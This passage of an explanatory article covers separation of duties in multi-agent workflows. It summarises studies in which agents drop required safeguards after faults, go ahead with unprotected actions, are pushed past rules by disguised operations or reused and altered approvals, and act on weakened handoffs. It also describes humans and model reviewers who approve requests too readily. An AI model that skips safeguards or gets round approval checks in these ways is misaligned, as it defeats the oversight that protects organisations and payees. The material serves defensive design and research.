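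With the original scopes, and A and B on the same model, only one model family can do the registering, entering and approving in the invoice workflow. People could cover these steps during an outage, but it would take two, because nobody may approve an invoice they entered. Two copies of C could release the payment and reconcile the account.

The invoice workflow's four rules require at least two different model families, so it needs at least three to ensure it can still be completed if one becomes unavailable. Adding the auditor's fifth rule raises that minimum to four.

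Estimates of availability can also go wrong if they treat agents as independent. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* uses the probability that each user is unavailable to estimate how many steps a given plan will complete. Suppose a workflow needs agents A, B and C, and each has a 99% chance of being available. If they fail independently, about 97% of runs can finish, and a spare copy of each agent would raise this to 99.97%. If every failure is an outage of one model they all share, 99% of runs can finish, which is slightly better than 97%, but adding spare copies doesn't improve it.

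### When an agent replans after a failure

A failed step can also change the workflow itself, because an agent may look for another way to reach its goal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents drop required safeguards when they do this. Each of the twelve tasks had a safeguard, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a file before uploading it or validating access before a database query.

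Seven models attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for 756 runs. The conditions were no injected faults, random faults, and faults aimed at the service that provided the safeguard. The researchers judged each run by what happened to the files and data, ignoring the agent's own account.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Any loss of protection | Protection dropped after a fault |
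|---|---|---|---|
| no faults | 251 | 33.5% | none |
| random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

A third of the runs without faults also skipped a safeguard, so replanning explains only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults it worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. The study did not include the strongest models available in late 2026.

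Of the 50 runs that dropped a protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task, so checking only for completion would have missed most of them. Similarly, an agent in an invoice workflow might release a payment without approval because it cannot reach the approval service. The supplier would be paid, and the separation rules could not detect the missing approval.

Clearer error messages did not solve this. In a further 1,296 runs with four models, agents dropped protections about equally often whether the service reported a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown status. In 68 runs, agents continued with an unprotected operation after a signature check correctly showed that the safeguard was not in place.

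An attacker could exploit this behaviour without giving the agent any instructions. For example, one application could use up a shared request quota so that another application's scans fail.

The defence that Ma and colleagues built, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to the effect it protects, whichever tool the agent uses. It works in three stages:

1. It keeps a list of conditions for each sensitive action, and evidence of which ones hold. A scan counts only for the exact file contents it examined.
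2. It tests the agent's new plan on copies of the data and rejects the plan if a condition would fail.
3. It checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

ARGUS lets an agent replace a failed backup tool with an ordinary file copy, as long as it makes the copy before changing the file. In a separate experiment with 864 runs, there were 97 losses of protection, none of them in the 576 runs scheduled with the defence. A correctly placed gate should prevent such losses, so the amount of work still completed is more informative.

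When the safeguard failed and the system only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When the system also listed the safe alternatives, it completed 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. A monitor for the WSP could give similar help, because the solver has already found which agents can take the next step. For example, it could report that A may register the supplier, as well as refusing B.

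A safe recovery procedure for the invoice workflow would keep the finished steps, remove the failed agent and run the solver again. It could assign the approval step to another authorised agent but could not remove the step. If no valid assignment remained, the procedure would stop the run and refer it to a person.

### Limiting what a changed plan can do

Replanning can also lead an agent to use more authority than its task needs. The system that Zhang and colleagues describe limits this by carrying a record of permitted actions, resources and purposes from step to step. The record starts with what the user granted, and each accepted step can only keep it the same or narrow it:

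authority after the step = authority before the step ∩ authority that the step passes on

The system builds the record from tool definitions, verified outputs and the user's session. It ignores the agent's explanations, since malicious text could have shaped them. If it blocks a call, nothing from that call can justify a later one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for connecting agents to tools. On 1,248 workflows written for the test, the system blocked all 1,008 that it should have, while the best simpler method missed 509. The researchers derived the correct answers from the same rules that the system enforces, so this result mainly confirms that the system follows its specification.

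Plans written by a language model were a harder test. The system blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden calls it reached (92.8%). The best simpler method, which combined a list of allowed tools with a record of resources used, blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). Neither blocked a legitimate call, but the test covered only decisions with a clear correct answer. In a separate test on a real file server, the system stopped nine unsafe calls before they reached the server. The median check took about 0.12 milliseconds, and 99% took under 0.4 milliseconds.

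This protection can make a workflow harder to complete. The current version rejects any step that draws on the outputs of two different earlier steps, such as a summary that combines two separately authorised reports. Reconciling an account could fail for the same reason if it compares the entered invoice with the payment record. The system would block this last step even though the workflow had a valid assignment and B had every permission.

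An organisation that uses both kinds of control should therefore test them together. If the authority check will always block B from performing a step, the solver's authorised set for that step should not include B.

### When to repeat the check

A result is valid only for the agents, permissions and rules used to produce it. Ma and colleagues tested what happens when a system relies on an old authorisation. In 112 scripted cases, the authority for an operation changed after the system had approved a recovery plan. The causes included revocation, expiry, a new policy and an offline authorisation service. A version that checked authority again when it acted rejected all 112 operations, while one that relied on the original approval rejected none.

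In a payment case, the approval covered one exact payment, so changing the fee from 20 to 21 cancelled it, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. The system could proceed after obtaining a new approval.

For the WSP, these changes should trigger a new check:

| Change | Why the old result may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| new tool | an agent may gain a new route to a step | measure its realised authority again |
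| new sub-agent | it may be a copy, or delegation may reduce its permissions | assign it to its groups and work out which steps it can perform |
| revoked or expired credential | every agent that uses it loses access | remove those agents and solve again |
| model update | the agent may change model family or lose an ability | test it, update the groups and review binding rules |
| new rule or step | earlier assignments may no longer be valid | solve again and rebuild any prepared monitor |

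Runs already in progress need their own checks, with the finished steps fixed to the agents that performed them. If an administrator revokes A's key just after A enters an invoice, no new run can finish under the original scopes, but the current run can, because B and C can perform the remaining steps. If the administrator revoked the key because it was stolen, somebody should review the invoice before B approves it.

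The opposite can happen in the widened workflow. If B is lost, new runs can still be completed, but a run whose steps so far were done by A, A, B and C, in that order, cannot be reconciled. Checking only whether a new invoice can be completed would miss every payment stuck at that point.

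## Testing whether the separation holds in operation

The solver treats the approval step, s3, as finished once B has performed it. The assignment A, A, B, C, B remains valid even if B approves every invoice without looking, or if C pays a different amount from the one B approved. Four conditions have to hold while the workflow runs if the separation rules are to prevent fraud:

| Condition | What could happen in the invoice workflow without it |
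|---|---|
| software outside the model enforces the rules | A approves an invoice it entered, despite instructions not to |
| each approval covers one exact action | B approves €500 and C pays €5,000 |
| each approval works only once | C pays the same invoice twice |
| no agent can change what another role relies on | A edits the invoice after B approves it, or edits the record of who entered it |

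Even then, the approver still has to notice a bad invoice.

### Why instructions are not enough

The simplest way to impose a separation rule is to put it in the agent's instructions. Qishuai Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested this by instructing Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to obtain explicit approval before any dangerous operation. Each model received the same instruction and judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions) and 94.7% of attempts to get a forbidden operation past the rules.

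These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working unattended might answer its own request. If a person answered instead, they would stop some of these operations. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused outright but asked for confirmation in about a third of its decisions. Five runs of the same case also agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable.

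### A planner, a gate, an executor and an auditor

Jing also built a system that enforces the rules in ordinary software. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate, a program with 17 fixed rules, allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the record afterwards. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the record.

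The test had 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden operation, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, and the main measure was how many disguised operations succeeded, leaving out five that could never have run. Five of the versions show where the improvement came from:

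| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| direct execution, no checks | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0% |
| gate that checks the text of commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0% |
| all four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0% |
| the same, with a check of file contents before execution | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0% |
| the same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 11.1% |

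The gate and the other roles stopped 79 of the 115 attacks that worked under direct execution, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. Without the sandbox, nearly a third of the attacks would have succeeded, even with the four roles fully separated.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect (7.6%), and one of those deleted a file outside the agent's folder. The two percentages match closely partly by coincidence, because the simulation predicted that only 3.0% of those 66 attacks would take effect, and they were different from the ones that did. Better evidence of the sandbox's value comes from 88 attacks run both with and without it, of which 45 took effect only when it was switched off.

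The sandbox also caused all the denials of ordinary work, blocking six of the 54 tasks, mainly because the gate allowed changes in places where the sandbox did not. A modeller who derived the authorised sets from the gate's rules alone would therefore include agents that the sandbox blocks.

Jing designed both the system and the test, and ran them on a single computer. The study also did not cover collusion between agents, which limits what an organisation can learn from it about the invoice workflow. Unlike a program with 17 fixed rules, B is an agent that A might persuade to make an exception, through the invoice or an accompanying message.

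### Tying an approval to one action

An early version of Jing's system tied each approval to a description of the action, so a file that changed after approval could still run. Checking the file's exact contents before execution raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version, which let an agent reuse an approval, blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts. Making each approval expire after one use raised that to 100%.

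Testing found both faults and two others, all of which design review had missed. One was a programming error that made certain requests always fail. The system recorded these failures as denials, so the error made it look stricter.

The other fault affected the record of actions. When two processes wrote to it at the same time, 9.66% of entries disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. A lock on the file stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. If a lost entry recorded that A entered an invoice, the workflow system cannot stop A from approving that invoice.

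*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares agent approvals with European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters to confirm a payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. The paper examines how ten software frameworks for agents handle approval. The action could be changed between approval and execution in four of the eight frameworks where this could be tested. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outside auditor could verify.

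Kodathala and colleagues move approval to a separate server that the agent cannot control. The server stores the requested action and shows its details to the user, whose phone signs that exact request. The server then runs only the stored version, once. The researchers used an automated prover to check that each approval covers one action and works only once. The proof that the user really approved that action also assumes that the server displays the details accurately and that the user decides based on them.

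In the invoice workflow, B's approval should therefore name the supplier, the bank account, the amount and the invoice number. The payment system should compare all four with what C submits and cancel the approval once the payment goes out.

### When a condition weakens in a handoff

Agents often pass work on in a written summary, which may not make clear that a condition is binding. Suppose B refuses an invoice until somebody supplies the purchase order. If the summary that reaches C says only that "the purchase order will follow", C may release the payment without breaking any separation rule, because a different agent performed each step.

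*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in invented office tasks, such as sharing a document that still needs a security review. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, which used six model configurations, a reviewing agent with all the information identified the missing approval. A model then wrote the handoff, and another agent chose an action without seeing the full policy. Any later failure therefore came from the handoff or from the agent that acted on it.

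| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| summarised it in a format that kept its main parts | 27.8% | 0% |
| cited an earlier case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| left it for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
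| summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Leaving the approval condition for the next agent to handle led to about twice as many forbidden actions as repeated summarising did, even though summarising damaged more handoffs. A vague instruction to sort out approval later may be more dangerous than an incomplete summary because it implies that the work can go ahead.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, by adding back four facts: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the acting agent recognised the condition rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related experiment, adding only the instruction to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while stating only what was missing left them at 73.4%.

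Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the handoffs were still damaged, so an agent that later read them without that instruction could make the original mistake.

The forbidden-action rates are probably higher than they would be in a careful deployment, because the acting agent's policy was normally to trust the handoff and not to stop for mere caveats. The rates also varied widely by model, from 0% with GPT-5.4 mini to 58.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro in its reasoning mode. For payments, it is safer to have C's payment tool look up B's decision in the workflow record than to rely on the handoff. The tool can then refuse to pay if the approval is missing or conditional.

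### Separations built into L3M

The *L3M* runtime, developed at Amazon, implements several of these conditions. It stops agents from granting themselves permissions. It also lets an agent edit a build file, which lists the commands that turn source code into a program, but only a person can approve the file. The approval stores a fingerprint of the exact contents the person read, so any later edit cancels the approval.

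This ties the approval to the file's exact contents but does not limit it to a single use, so the same file can run repeatedly until somebody changes it. That suits software builds, which are normally repeated, but a payment would need an approval that also expires after one use.

Other separations in L3M are optional. For example, an agent with no permissions can read an untrusted web page and answer a question about it with only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Malicious text on the page can then pass on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information per question, as long as timing and failures carry no extra information. An organisation could use this pattern to check whether the bank details in a supplier's email match those on file. The answer could still be wrong, but instructions in the email could not reach the agent that handles the money.

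L3M also uses a second model to review risky actions. This reviewer has no tools, unlike the reviewer in Codex Auto, which could change some things itself. If L3M's reviewer objects, the first agent can withdraw the action, find a safer one or defend its choice. A person decides only if the two still disagree, which happened in 2.4% of reviewed calls in a test on 37 computing tasks. The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of reviewed calls and gave up the action in another 2%.

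Review did not noticeably change how many tasks the agents completed, but it required about 85% more model calls. When the command line was removed, nothing needed review, but the agents solved fewer tasks. They solved 27.0% in at least one of three attempts, compared with 41.7% when they had a command line and no review.

L3M's developers proved many of the individual checks correct, including the rule against self-granting, but they did not prove the whole runtime secure. They describe model review as an extra layer of defence rather than a firm boundary.

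### How carefully people approve

Many organisations would rather have a person approve risky actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. In a March 2026 sample of OpenAI's internal use, a model that reviews requests in Codex approved 99.1% of them. To judge an approver, an organisation needs to know how many bad requests the approver catches.

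Anthropic measured how often people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing the study's purpose. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

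People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions too readily. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

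Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The survey data were self-reported and the sample was not representative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may keep approving requests because of fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long history of approvals is weak evidence that they trust the agent.

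Part of the problem is how little people see when they are asked to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

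Better information seems to help people review an agent's actions more carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge because it shows what the agent is trying to do, although users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

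### Choosing between human and model approvers

In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check, which uses a model, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen only to 89.6%.

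Anthropic ran this comparison while promoting its automated check, so the result needs independent confirmation. Outside testers at Apollo Research found that the check missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

A model approver's decisions also depend heavily on what it sees. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models requests in which the agent was trying to do something the user had not asked for. The models refused 30% of these requests when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98% when they saw details taken directly from the requested action. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on the description but refused it when they saw the full list of recipients.

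The fuller display also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the figure would have been about 2%. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would benefit as much from the fuller display.

An approver can also receive too many requests. In all seven cases where Kodathala and colleagues could test this, the framework set no limit on how many approvals an agent could request at once. Even with limits in place, their simulated human eventually approved a harmful request in about half the trials where the agent kept asking. The workflow system should therefore cap the number of requests and stop an agent that keeps resubmitting an action after a refusal.

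*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that commercial agents often make users choose between answering every permission request themselves and leaving that to a model they can barely control. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the model reviewer in Codex, is an example of the second. If it refuses a request, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user.

For invoices, combining model and human review makes more sense. A model can compare every invoice with its purchase order, and a person can review the few that are large or unusual. Both should see the supplier, amount and bank account as the payment system recorded them, with A's explanation kept separate. The person is more likely to stay attentive with ten decisions a day than with several hundred, and may also catch mistakes that two agents running on similar models would share.

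The organisation can test both approvers by occasionally adding a fake invoice, including late in the day and after a long run of genuine ones. The payment system should block payment on these test invoices even if both approvers accept them.
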